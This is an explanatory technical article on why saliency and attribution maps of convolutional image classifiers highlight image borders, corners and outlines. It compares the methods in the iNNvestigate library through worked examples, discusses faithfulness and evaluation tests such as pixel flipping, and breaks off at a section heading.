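# Why attribution maps of image classifiers highlight borders, corners and other irrelevant regions

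## What an attribution map claims, and three reasons a border can be highlighted

An attribution map is an array the size of an image that gives each pixel a score for its share in a classifier's output. Researchers usually print it as a heat map over the photograph, bright where the scores are high. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists seven names for it, including sensitivity map, pixel attribution map and feature relevance. People make these maps to learn why a neural network put a photograph into one class rather than another. Often the map looks reasonable, such as when it highlights the greyhound in a picture that the network classified as a greyhound. But some maps are bright along the border of the image, in a corner that holds nothing of interest, or along the contours of objects unrelated to the class.

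An attribution map can highlight a border for at least three reasons. Depending on the reason, the right response is to retrain the model, change its architecture, or discard the map. Telling the reasons apart requires some knowledge of how the network processes an image.

### From pixels to logits

Most of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks. A greyscale image enters the network as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, and a colour image as three grids, for red, green and blue. The first layer has a small grid of weights called a kernel, commonly 3×3. In an operation called a convolution, the kernel slides over the image, and at each position the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds the products and a constant, and writes the sum into an output grid. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the open online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an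 example in which a 2×2 kernel with the weights 0, 1, 2 and 3 is applied to a patch with the pixel values 0, 1, 3 and 4, producing 0×0 + 1×1 + 2×3 + 3×4 = 19.

The output grid is called a feature map, and its values are high where the patch underneath matches the kernel's pattern of weights. Training sets these weights. A layer has many kernels and so produces many feature maps, which the next layer convolves. A value deep in the network therefore depends on a wide patch of the original image, called its receptive field.

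Two simpler operations come between the convolutions. ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes max(0, x), which replaces every negative number with zero. Pooling shrinks a feature map by replacing each small block of numbers with its maximum or average.

The network's final output is a raw score for each class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In the example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all three doesn't change them. A map of the chicken logit can therefore highlight pixels that raise all three logits equally and so don't affect which class wins.

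Zero padding is the detail that matters most for borders. A 3×3 kernel fits into a 5×5 image in only nine positions, so the output shrinks to 3×3. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Padding, Stride, and Dilation*, ten layers with 5×5 kernels cut a 240×240 image to 200×200 and discard 30% of its area, all of it along the borders. The usual remedy is to put a ring of zeros around the input of each layer. With one such ring, the 5×5 image becomes 7×7, the 3×3 kernel fits in 25 positions, and the output is 5×5 again. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) illustrates this case under the name "half padding". But the zeros are invented data, and at a corner of the image they make up five of the nine numbers under the kernel.

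### Borders and outlines

The word "edge" is ambiguous in this subject, and the same textbook uses both meanings. In its chapter on padding, an "edge pixel" is a pixel at the rim of the image, but in its chapter on convolutions, an edge is the place where an object stops and the brightness changes. The convolution chapter's example is a 6×8-pixel image, white at both sides with four black columns in the middle. A kernel with weights 1 and −1 gives 1 where white turns to black, −1 where black turns to white, and 0 everywhere else.

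A remark that a method "highlights edges" might refer to a bright frame around the photograph or to a tracing of the bird in it, and these are different faults with different evidence. Here, *border* means the outermost pixels of the image, *corner* means the place where two borders meet, and *outline* means a sharp change of brightness inside the image. Border and outline effects can overlap, because a bright photograph inside a ring of zeros has an abrupt change of brightness all the way round, and a kernel that responds to outlines will respond there too.

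### What the scores assert

Attribution methods are post-hoc, which means they analyze an already trained network without changing it. Rao, Böhle and Schiele sort them into three families in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. Some methods carry a signal backwards from the logit to the pixels, some weight the feature maps of a late layer, and some alter parts of the image and measure how the output changes.

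Attribution methods all return an array of scores, but the scores mean different things. In a gradient map, a high score means that a slight change to the pixel would change the logit a lot. Other methods compare the photograph with a reference image, such as a plain grey one, and divide the difference between the two outputs among the pixels. A pixel can score zero in a gradient map and high under one of these other methods. Suppose a red beak has already pushed a unit in the network to its limit. Making the beak slightly redder changes nothing, so the gradient there is zero, but painting it grey would lower the logit.

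Giving each pixel one number also assumes that pixels contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat heat maps as claims about which parts of the input mattered more than others, and point out that such claims depend on this assumption. They call it the linearity assumption and do not endorse it. Their paper is about text, but the same problem arises with images. If leaves raise the logit for a woodland bird only when a bird-like shape is also present, no single score for the leaves can show this dependence.

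### Three explanations of one bright corner

A classifier might correctly identify the species of a small bird on a branch, a little right of centre in a photograph. The attribution map might still be faint over the bird and very bright in the lower-left corner, where a person can see only some blurred leaves.

The *content* explanation is that the model used what is in the highlighted region. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that photographs of a bird species may all have the same kind of background, such as trees, so the background helps to predict the label. The corner might also contain a photographer's mark too faint to notice. A feature like that mark, which predicts the label in the dataset but has nothing to do with the object, is called a shortcut. Some real classifiers have relied on shortcuts at the image border. Under this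 explanation the map is correct, but the model is a concern for anyone who wants a bird classifier.

The *architecture* explanation is that the highlight comes from how the network handles position. Border pixels fall under fewer kernel positions than pixels in the middle, and their neighbours on one side are zeros. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) showed that padding can make a convolutional network respond differently to the same pattern depending on where it appears. Padding left artifacts in the feature maps and, where the layers applied it unevenly, made the learned weights asymmetric. In object detection, this caused blind spots where the network missed small objects. If something similar caused the bright corner, the corner is highlighted because of its position rather than because of the leaves.

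On the *attribution-rule* explanation, the highlight comes from how the method divides up scores or passes them back through the layers, and the corner had no effect on the bird's logit. For example, a rule that favours sharp changes of brightness would highlight a twig against the sky for almost any classifier. *Saliency Maps* compares methods that are insensitive to the model to edge detectors, which find outlines in an image without a trained network.

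The explanations make different predictions about what happens when someone alters the photograph.

| Explanation | Crop away the strips along the left and bottom | Move the bird, leave the background alone |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The highlight goes with the leaves, and the bird's logit falls | The highlight stays on the leaves |
| Architecture | A highlight appears in the new lower-left corner, whatever that corner shows | The highlight stays in the corner; a bird moved into the corner may get a different logit |
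| Attribution rule | Losing the leaves does not lower the logit; the highlight settles on the new corner or on the next strong outline, depending on the rule | A rule that traces outlines follows the bird; a rule that favours a position does not |

Moving the bird does little to show whether content or architecture caused the highlight, because the highlight stays in place in either case. Cropping separates these two causes better. Neither change reveals a faulty attribution rule if one looks only at the map, because such a rule can produce the same patterns as the other two causes. Detecting it also requires tracking the logit, and it helps to run a different attribution method on the same network and photograph, since there is no reason to expect a highlight created by one rule to appear under another.

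Even then the result may be hard to interpret. Most classifiers expect a fixed image size, so a crop has to be enlarged to fit, which makes the bird bigger. Pasting the bird into a new place leaves a seam. The causes can also combine. Dive into Deep Learning observes that later layers can learn to use the frame left by zero padding as a cue to position. In such a network the border does contribute to the output, although the contribution comes from the padding and not from anything in the photograph.

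### Faithful maps and plausible maps

All three explanations can produce exactly the same map, so the map alone can't show which one applies. A viewer can judge whether the map looks sensible, but that is a separate property. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An attribution map is faithful if its scores match what the model used, whether or not a person finds them sensible.

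A map can correctly show what the network used and still look wrong to a person. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of a classifier for tumours in X-ray images. If every training image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, the network will learn the cross. A correct map then highlights the cross, and a doctor will call it a bad map. The opposite error, accepting an incorrect map because it looks right, is harder to catch. If a map neatly covers the bird in a photograph, a viewer has no reason to question it, even if the network classified the photograph by the leaves.

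Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also object to testing faithfulness by whether an explanation helps people in their work. To show why, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the explanations that look better and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

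*Saliency Maps* applies three methods to ordinary images classified by VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network. The network classifies a photograph of a dog beside a book as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The gradient map highlights the dog and some areas around the book, but Grad-CAM, a coarser method, highlights only the book. For a bowl of ramen, one method highlights eggs, meat and the area around the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM highlights egg and the upper part of the bowl. The chapter concludes that "we just do not know" which of these regions the network used.

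Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies the model and so must fail on some inputs. They therefore find it more useful to ask which models and inputs a method is faithful enough for. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this. In work on language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, which researchers approach through proxies based on different assumptions.

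### Where ground truth comes from

For an ordinary photograph, there is no correct answer to check an attribution map against. Treating the bird's pixels as the correct answer would assume that the network used the bird, when it may have used the trees. For this reason, Domeniconi and colleagues call ground truth on real-world datasets "fundamentally ill-defined."

Some tests are designed to work without it. Average Drop dims the image wherever the map is dark and measures how much the classifier's confidence falls. A map that is bright everywhere dims nothing and gets a perfect score. Domeniconi and colleagues also tested a map with the value 0.5 at every pixel except two, using 1,000 photographs and four networks. It scored about as well as genuine attribution methods, both on Average Drop and on a composite measure designed to penalise trivial maps. It scored worse on a stricter test that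 removes pixels in the order of their scores.

The alternative is to build tests whose correct explanations are "available by design", and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) reviews such work. One way is to construct the images. Domeniconi and colleagues drew circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, over crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with the same mix of backgrounds for all six classes. Their networks reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds, so the researchers treated the shape's pixels as the correct map and any score on the background as an error.

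That inference is reasonable, but it may be wrong. *XAI-Units* (2025) objects to relying on data alone, because models can predict equally well from different features, and proposes writing the model by hand as well. A score on an uninformative background is also not always a mistake, because a network can make good use of pixels that reveal nothing about the class. For instance, it can estimate the overall brightness from the background and correct for it. *Feature salience* (2026), a study that planted watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs, allows for this and calls such pixels suppressors.

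Restricting the network's connections avoids both objections. Rao and colleagues arranged four photographs in a 2×2 grid and gave each its own classification head, the final part of the network that computes the logits, with no connection to the other three photographs. Those three cannot influence that head's logits, however the network was trained, so any nonzero score a method gives them is wrong. The test doesn't show which pixels of the connected photograph mattered. Rao and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary networks are not built this way, and they added a version that cuts only some of the connections.

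## The attribution methods in iNNvestigate and what each computes

Judging whether an attribution rule created a bright border requires knowing what the rule computes. iNNvestigate, an open-source Python library that runs many attribution methods on the same trained network, offers a convenient set to examine. *iNNvestigate neural networks!* (Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2018) lists the methods the library shipped with: the gradient map, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Deconvnet, Guided Backprop, PatternNet, PatternAttribution, Deep Taylor, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with three different rules. The paper describes all of these as "analyzing" a network, rather than "explaining" or "interpreting" it, because the methods rest on different assumptions and have different aims.

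Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, sort attribution methods by what they are meant to show. Gradient maps and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the logit is to each pixel. Deconvnet, Guided Backprop and PatternNet estimate the signal, the part of the image that made the network's units respond. The remaining methods give each pixel a share of the logit.

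A network with two pixels is enough to show how far these aims diverge. It has two ReLU units, one logit y and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂),  y = 3h₁ − h₂

For the "image" x = (3, 2), the units are h₁ = 6 − 2 = 4 and h₂ = −3 + 4 = 1, and the logit is y = 12 − 1 = 11.

### Sensitivity: the gradient map and SmoothGrad

The gradient map gives pixel i the score ∂f/∂xᵢ, where f is the logit. Backpropagation computes this score from the output downwards by multiplying the weights along each path and summing the products, leaving out any path through a ReLU unit whose output was zero. Both units are active here. For the first pixel, the path to y through h₁ contributes 3 × 2 = 6 and the path through h₂ contributes (−1) × (−1) = 1, so the score is 7. The second pixel's score is 3 × (−1) + (−1) × 2 = −5, so the map is (7, −5). The pixel values 3 and 2 affect the map only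 by determining which units are active. The image (6, 4) activates the same units and would give the same map.

Gradient maps of deep networks look noisy. SmoothGrad adds random noise to N copies of the image, computes a map for each and averages them:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) · Σₖ ∂f/∂x (x + nₖ),  with nₖ drawn from a normal distribution of variance σ²

With σ = 1 in the two-pixel network, the noise switches h₂ off in about a third of the copies, and the average gradient is about (6.5, −4.2). Alber and colleagues implemented SmoothGrad as a wrapper around the gradient, and the wrapper can also be used with other methods.

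An early report of a highlighted border came from plain sensitivity analysis. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) trained a small network on pairs of handwritten digits to output 100 if the image contained a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. When they mapped the squared derivatives, a considerable amount of the score lay on the border of the image, where there is no information. They do not explain why. A plausible reason is that border pixels hardly vary, so training does little to remove their random initial weights. If so, the map showed sensitivity correctly, since a white mark on the border would have changed the output, but it doesn't help explain why this particular image scored 100.

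### Signal: Deconvnet, Guided Backprop and PatternNet

Deconvnet and Guided Backprop use the same backward pass as the gradient except at the ReLU units. Suppose a ReLU unit had input z in the forward pass and receives a value s from the layer above in the backward pass. The gradient passes s on if z > 0, Deconvnet passes it on if s > 0 regardless of z, and Guided Backprop passes it on only if both are positive.

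In the example, the values arriving at h₁ and h₂ are 3 and −1. Guided Backprop drops the −1 and sends 3 × (2, −1) = (6, −3) to the pixels. Deconvnet gives the same result for this image, but not for x = (1, 3), where h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 5. There the gradient is (1, −2) and Guided Backprop returns (0, 0), while Deconvnet still returns (6, −3). It would return (6, −3) for any image, because nothing in its backward pass depends on the pixels. (In larger networks, max-pooling brings back some dependence, since the backward pass returns the value to whichever position held the maximum.)

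Dropping negative values removes all trace of the unit h₂, which lowers the logit, from both maps. The scores (6, −3) add up to 3, which doesn't correspond to anything in the network's output. Dropping negative values also makes the maps crisper, which is a reason for caution because crisp maps of this kind can appear even when the network has learned nothing.

Kindermans and colleagues object that Deconvnet and Guided Backprop fail even on a linear model, the simplest case. They use an image of two pixels. The first carries the quantity y that the model should recover, and both carry the same disturbance ε, so x = y · (1, 0) + ε · (1, 1). With y = 1 and ε = 2, the image is again (3, 2). A linear model has to subtract the second pixel from the first to cancel the disturbance, so its weights are w = (1, −1). The gradient, Deconvnet and Guided Backprop all return these weights. This makes the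 second pixel as prominent as the first, although it holds only disturbance and the signal lies in the direction (1, 0).

PatternNet learns that direction from training data instead of reading it off the weights. For a linear unit with output y, the direction, or pattern, is a = cov[x, y] / σ²ᵧ, the covariance of input and output divided by the output's variance. For a ReLU unit it is

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y]) / (wᵀE₊[xy] − wᵀE₊[x]·E[y])

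where E₊ is an average over only those inputs that activate the unit. PatternNet then runs the ordinary gradient computation with every weight vector w replaced by its pattern a₊. In the linear example it recovers (1, 0).

To test whether the problem extends to real networks, Kindermans and colleagues subtracted the estimated signal and measured how much information about each VGG-16 unit's output remained. In the higher layers, the weight directions did little better than random directions. The learned patterns did much better, partly because the researchers had derived them from the same criterion.

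A more basic disagreement remains about what a good map should show. The second pixel in the example is a suppressor, which the model must use to cancel the disturbance, so a map that scores it zero is not entirely faithful.

### Shares: gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and LRP

Gradient × input isn't on the library's list, but several methods on the list reduce to it. It multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value:

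xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For the two-pixel network this gives (3 × 7, 2 × (−5)) = (21, −10), and the scores add up to the logit, 11.

Integrated Gradients compares the image x with a reference image x′, which its users call the baseline. It averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies by the difference:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, a sum replaces the integral; Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, uses 32 steps. Averaging solves the red beak problem because the line from the baseline passes through the range where more red still makes a difference. In the two-pixel network with x′ = (0, 0), both units are active along the whole line, so the gradient never changes and the result is again (21, −10).

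LRP starts at the output with a relevance equal to the logit and works down one layer at a time. If zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ is what input i contributed to unit j, and zⱼ is the sum of these contributions, the basic rule, LRP-Z, is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

h₁ contributes 12 to y and h₂ contributes −1, so their relevances are 12 and −1. The two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to h₁, which sum to 4, so the relevance of 12 splits proportionally into 18 and −6. They contribute −3 and 4 to h₂, which sum to 1, so the relevance of −1 splits into 3 and −4. The first input's total relevance is 18 + 3 = 21, and the second's is −6 − 4 = −10.

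The Z rule agrees with gradient × input because it keeps the relevance of each unit equal to its value times its gradient, layer by layer. This equality holds at the output, where the gradient is 1. Suppose it holds in some layer, so that Rⱼ = hⱼgⱼ. An active ReLU unit passes its input on unchanged, so hⱼ = zⱼ and the zⱼ in the rule cancels. This leaves Rᵢ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ, which is the value times the gradient one layer further down. The argument requires ReLU units, the Z rule in every layer, and biases treated as inputs with the constant value 1. These biases receive some of the relevance, so the pixel scores no longer add up to the logit. The argument also holds for networks with max-pooling.

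LRP-epsilon adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ, to prevent division by numbers close to zero:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

*Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the ε-rule's result remains highly similar to gradient × input in ReLU networks. A large ε dampens the attributions. With ε = 1, the two-pixel map becomes about (14.6, −6.2), which sums to only about three quarters of the logit.

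The alpha-beta rule separates positive contributions z⁺ from negative ones z⁻ and divides the relevance within each group:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · z⁺ᵢⱼ / z⁺ⱼ + β · z⁻ᵢⱼ / z⁻ⱼ) · Rⱼ,  with α + β = 1

(Some papers write the second term with a minus sign and require α − β = 1.) With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. All 11 units of relevance go to h₁, the only unit that raised the logit, and from there to x₁, the only pixel that raised h₁. The map is (11, 0). With α = 2 and β = −1, the map is (55, −44), which also adds up to 11.

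The version with β = 0 is popular because its maps are clean, but it can produce nearly the same map for different classes. If the network has a second class with the logit y₂ = h₁ − 3h₂ = 1, the rule again sends all the relevance through h₁ and returns (1, 0), which looks identical to the first map once both are scaled to full brightness. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show the same problem in VGG-16, where the alpha-beta maps of a photograph of a cat and a dog highlight nearly the same areas for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog". Applying LRP-Z, Guided Backprop or PatternAttribution to the whole network hardly separated the classes either. Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommend combining the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output with the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers and often a "flat" rule at the input, which divides each unit's relevance equally among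 all its inputs.

### Shares: Deep Taylor and PatternAttribution

Deep Taylor arrives at similar rules from a different direction. For each unit it looks for a root point x̃, a nearby input at which the unit's output is zero, and divides the relevance in proportion to wᵢⱼ · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ). The rule that results depends on which inputs count as possible. If inputs cannot be negative, as in layers that follow a ReLU, Montavon and colleagues obtain the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. If any real number is possible, relevance goes to each input in proportion to its squared weight. For pixels that lie between a lowest value l and a highest value h, they obtain

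Rᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ / (Σₖ qₖⱼ) · Rⱼ,  with qᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ − l·w⁺ᵢⱼ − h·w⁻ᵢⱼ

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. If 0 is black and 4 is white in the two-pixel image, the result is (8.25, 2.75). The second pixel has a positive score even though it lowers h₁, because it lowers h₁ less than a white pixel would have. A negative logit is a problem for this whole family. At x = (1, 3), where y = −5, nothing contributes positively to y, and the rule divides zero by zero.

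PatternAttribution is Deep Taylor with a root point learned from data. It runs the gradient computation with each weight vector w replaced by w ⊙ a₊, the elementwise product of the weights and the pattern. In the linear example it returns (1, 0), whereas gradient × input returns (3, −2), the sum of (1, 0) from the signal and (2, −2) from the disturbance. The disturbance's two contributions cancel when added together, but both still appear in the map. Kindermans and colleagues attribute the noisy look of LRP-Z maps to such contributions. When they erased 9×9-pixel patches of photographs in the order of each map's scores, VGG-16's confidence fell fastest with PatternAttribution.

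### How large the scores can get

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) examines why some LRP maps vary less than gradient maps when the image changes slightly. It writes both kinds of map as products of matrices, one per layer. For the gradient, the matrices contain the weights, so the best general bound on the scores is the product of the norms of all the weight matrices. For the alpha-beta rule, the matrices contain proportions, so the weights' overall scale cancels. When the backward pass starts from 1 and β = 0, the scores are never negative and add up to at most 1, however large the weights. With α = 2 and β = −1, the bounds grow with depth, and in a two-layer network the positive scores can add up to at most 8 and the negative ones to at most −4. The map (55, −44) started from 11, so its shares are 5 and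 −4, and the negative share equals the bound.

Standard LRP starts from the logit, so larger weights that raise the logit also raise every score in the map. The theorem starts from 1 instead, so it concerns how the rule divides a given total.

To test the consequences, Binder and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and averaged the maps of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies of each. They measured the distance between two such averages from separate sets of copies. For ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, with 25 noisy copies, the median distance for the squared gradient was 447 times the distance for LRP with β = 0. Most of that gap is a difference in units. After they scaled all the averages to the same length, the ratio was 2.2, and for the variant with α = 2 it was 1.0. The advantage of β = 0 was roughly two to five times across the three networks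 they tried.

A stable map can still be wrong. Binder and colleagues say this independence from the size of the weights also explains why randomizing a network's weights changes LRP maps so little. The supplement to the 2026 conference version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* adds that faithfulness, measured by altering the highest-scoring pixels first, deteriorates when LRP weights negative contributions too heavily.

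### The same picture in different numbers

Several of these formulas contain the pixel value xᵢ, but the number that represents black is only a convention. One program stores black as 0 and white as 1, and another stores them as −1 and 0. If every input shifts by m, subtracting wᵀm from each first-layer bias compensates exactly, leaving every activation, logit and gradient unchanged.

In the two-pixel network, lowering both inputs by 3 turns the image (3, 2) into (0, −1). Adding a bias of 3 to each hidden unit restores h₁ = 4, h₂ = 1 and y = 11. The picture and the decision stay the same, but some of the attribution maps change.

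| Method | Original numbers | All inputs lowered by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | (7, −5) | (7, −5) |
| Deconvnet, Guided Backprop | (6, −3) | (6, −3) |
| Gradient × input, LRP-Z | (21, −10) | (0, 5) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | (21, −10) | (0, 5) |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (21, −10) | (21, −10) |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | (11, 0) | (0, 2.75) |
| Deep Taylor with pixel bounds | (8.25, 2.75) | (8.25, 2.75) |

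Under gradient × input, the highest pixel score drops to zero and the other pixel's score changes sign. The biases account for the remaining 6 points of the logit. The scores from Deep Taylor with pixel bounds don't change, because its formula depends only on how far a pixel is from black and from white.

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for pixel values from −1 to 0 by changing only the first-layer biases. Both networks were 98.3% accurate and agreed on every image. The gradient, Guided Backprop, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline each gave the same maps for both networks. Gradient × input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline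 of zeros gave different maps for each. SmoothGrad gave the same maps for both only when the method it was applied to did.

They then shifted the inputs by a checkerboard image instead of a constant and corrected the biases. The checkerboard appeared in the maps of gradient × input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with either baseline. In a further test, they solved for the shift that would make gradient × input produce a hand-drawn cat, and limited it to ±0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The same methods' maps then showed the cat as the reason for classifying a digit. Of the methods that divide up the logit, only PatternAttribution resisted both manipulations.

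This is strong evidence that gradient × input and LRP-Z maps don't depend only on the picture and the decision. It is weaker evidence against Integrated Gradients. A baseline of zeros is a black image in one coding and a white image in the other, so the two maps compare the digit with different things and should be expected to differ. In the checkerboard test, the "black" baseline was a uniform image filled with the lowest pixel value, which no longer represented black after the shift. If the baseline had shifted with the image, the formula would have given the same map as before. The experiment does show that someone can go wrong by leaving the baseline at its default without knowing what zero looks like. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalizing the data before computing the map, but note that this doesn't protect against every transformation.

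### Black strips and mean-coloured strips

With VGG-16's usual preprocessing, an input pixel of (0, 0, 0) represents the average colour of the training images. The preprocessing subtracts this average (about 104 for blue, 117 for green and 124 for red on a scale from 0 to 255) from every pixel. A black pixel therefore enters the network as (−104, −117, −124) and a white one as roughly (151, 138, 131).

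Many photographs have uniform strips along two sides, for instance because someone padded them to make them square. If the gradient is 0.01 in every colour channel throughout such a strip, gradient × input, summed over the channels, gives each pixel −3.45 if the strip is black, 4.2 if it is white and 0.39 if it is mid-grey. If the strip has the average colour, every pixel scores exactly 0, whatever the gradient. Although the logit is equally sensitive to all four strips, a heat map of absolute values would show the black and white ones as bright borders, the mid-grey one faintly and the average-coloured one not at all.

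| Method | Black strip | Strip of the average colour |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Can score | Can score |
| Gradient × input, LRP-Z | Can score | Always 0 |
| LRP with α = 1, β = 0 down to the pixels | Can score | Always 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | Can score | Always 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Always 0 | Can score |
| Integrated Gradients, white baseline | Can score | Can score |
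| Deep Taylor with pixel bounds, or a flat rule at the input | Can score | Can score |

So a frame that appears under gradient × input and vanishes when the strip is repainted in the average colour may only reflect the multiplication by large pixel values. Repainting also changes the network's input, so the logit has to be checked as well. Padding complicates the comparison because the zeros it adds around the input correspond to the average colour after this preprocessing, which creates an abrupt step where they meet a black strip.

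The bright frame around a black strip makes some sense if the comparison is with an image of the average colour, since black is a large departure from it. If the gradient stayed constant between the two images, each pixel would have contributed exactly −3.45 to the change in the logit. But few people looking at the map have that comparison in mind. Integrated Gradients makes the baseline explicit but offers no way to choose a neutral one. Alber varied the baseline from black through grey to white for a single photograph and got noticeably different maps, although none of the three baselines contains any information.

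Integrated Gradients gives no attribution to a pixel that already has the baseline's value, even if the logit depends on that pixel. In the two-pixel network with x′ = (0, 2), the second pixel matches the baseline, so the method returns (15, 0), although changing that pixel would move the logit by 5 for every unit of change. Similarly, if the photographs of one class all had black strips and the classifier had learned to recognise the class by them, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would leave the strips dark in every map.

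## Comparing attribution methods with iNNvestigate and later toolkits

A researcher can check whether a bright border comes from one attribution method by running several methods on the same network and image. In 2018 this usually meant gathering code from several research groups, because the packages that combined methods covered only gradient-based ones. Alber and colleagues released iNNvestigate that year to put many kinds of method into one library, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published their paper in 2019.

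### One interface for many methods

The user gives iNNvestigate the name of a method and a trained network built with the deep-learning framework Keras. The library returns an "analyzer" that turns images into maps. For PatternNet and PatternAttribution, the analyzer must first learn the patterns. Alber and colleagues report that this takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, even for a dataset as large as ImageNet.

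All the methods in iNNvestigate share the code that works backwards from the output to the pixels, and each adds only its own rule for particular layers. A difference between two maps is therefore more likely to come from the rules than from how two programmers handled the same network. The shared code also makes the library fast. In Alber's tests on 512 images with VGG-16, it ran up to 29 times faster than an older LRP toolbox on a CPU and up to 510 times faster on a GPU.

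The 2018 paper's figure shows each method's map for several ImageNet networks in a grid. Some cells are blank because the method did not yet support that architecture. Alber and colleagues, who chose the neutral word "analyzing", do not say which maps are right and leave the interpretation to the user.

Alber later made a similar grid for a photograph labelled "baseball". Maps from the same method differed considerably between networks, and some methods produced very sparse maps on the deeper ones. The methods also seemed to disagree more on more complex architectures. A method may therefore highlight a border for VGG-16 but not for ResNet-50, and this difference doesn't show that the VGG-16 map was wrong.

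Alber also used the library to search a whole dataset for classes that VGG-16 recognised by their surroundings. He made LRP maps of ImageNet's validation photographs and compared the scores inside and outside the box that marks each object. "Basketball" had the smallest share of its score inside the box, which suggests that the network had learned the sports scene rather than the ball. This argument relies on the maps being faithful, but it has independent support from one photograph of a basketball without sports scenery, which the network classified as a ping-pong ball.

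How the scores are displayed also affects what a viewer sees. The example code in the library's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *A toolbox to iNNvestigate neural networks' predictions!*, sums each pixel's scores over the three colour channels, then divides the map by its largest absolute value. If a pixel scores 5 in red, −5 in green and 0 in blue, the sum is 0 and the pixel looks irrelevant, although the vector of its three scores has a length of about 7.1. If a single border pixel is ten times as strong as anything on the bird, the division reduces the whole bird to at most a tenth of full brightness. The library also has two simple controls, one that returns the image itself as the map and one that returns random noise.

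### Pixel flipping

People comparing maps side by side may simply choose the one they like best, so iNNvestigate includes a more objective test called pixel flipping, or perturbation analysis in its paper. The test divides the image into regions, or single pixels, and ranks them by their scores in the map. It replaces the highest-ranked region with a fill value, such as black or grey, and records the classifier's new score for the class. It then replaces the next region as well, and continues until it has replaced the whole image. If the map ranks the regions relevant to the decision first, the class score should fall quickly.

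Suppose the bird photograph has four regions: the bird, the branch, the leafy corner and the sky. Map A ranks them in that order, while map B puts the corner first and keeps the others in order. The class probabilities might be as follows.

| Regions replaced | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The usual summary is the area under the curve, often called the deletion score, and lower is better. With straight lines between the points, the score is about 0.31 for map A and 0.46 for map B. Map B scores worse because replacing the corner hardly affected this network. If the network had relied on the leaves, the first replacement would have lowered the probability sharply, and map B could have scored better than map A. Pixel flipping can therefore give a good score to a map that looks wrong to a person.

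However, the deletion score is poor at detecting thin false borders. In a 224×224 image, the outermost ring contains 892 of the 50,176 pixels, or 1.8%. Suppose a map wrongly ranks this entire ring first but is otherwise perfect, and replacing the ring has no effect on the class score. The rest of the deletion curve moves to the right by 1.8% of its width, which adds at most 0.018 to the area under the curve, even though a viewer would see a bright frame around the photograph.

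A related test, insertion, starts from an image that contains only the fill value and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. If the ranking is good, the class score should rise quickly, so a larger area under the score curve is better.

### Removing pixels and retraining

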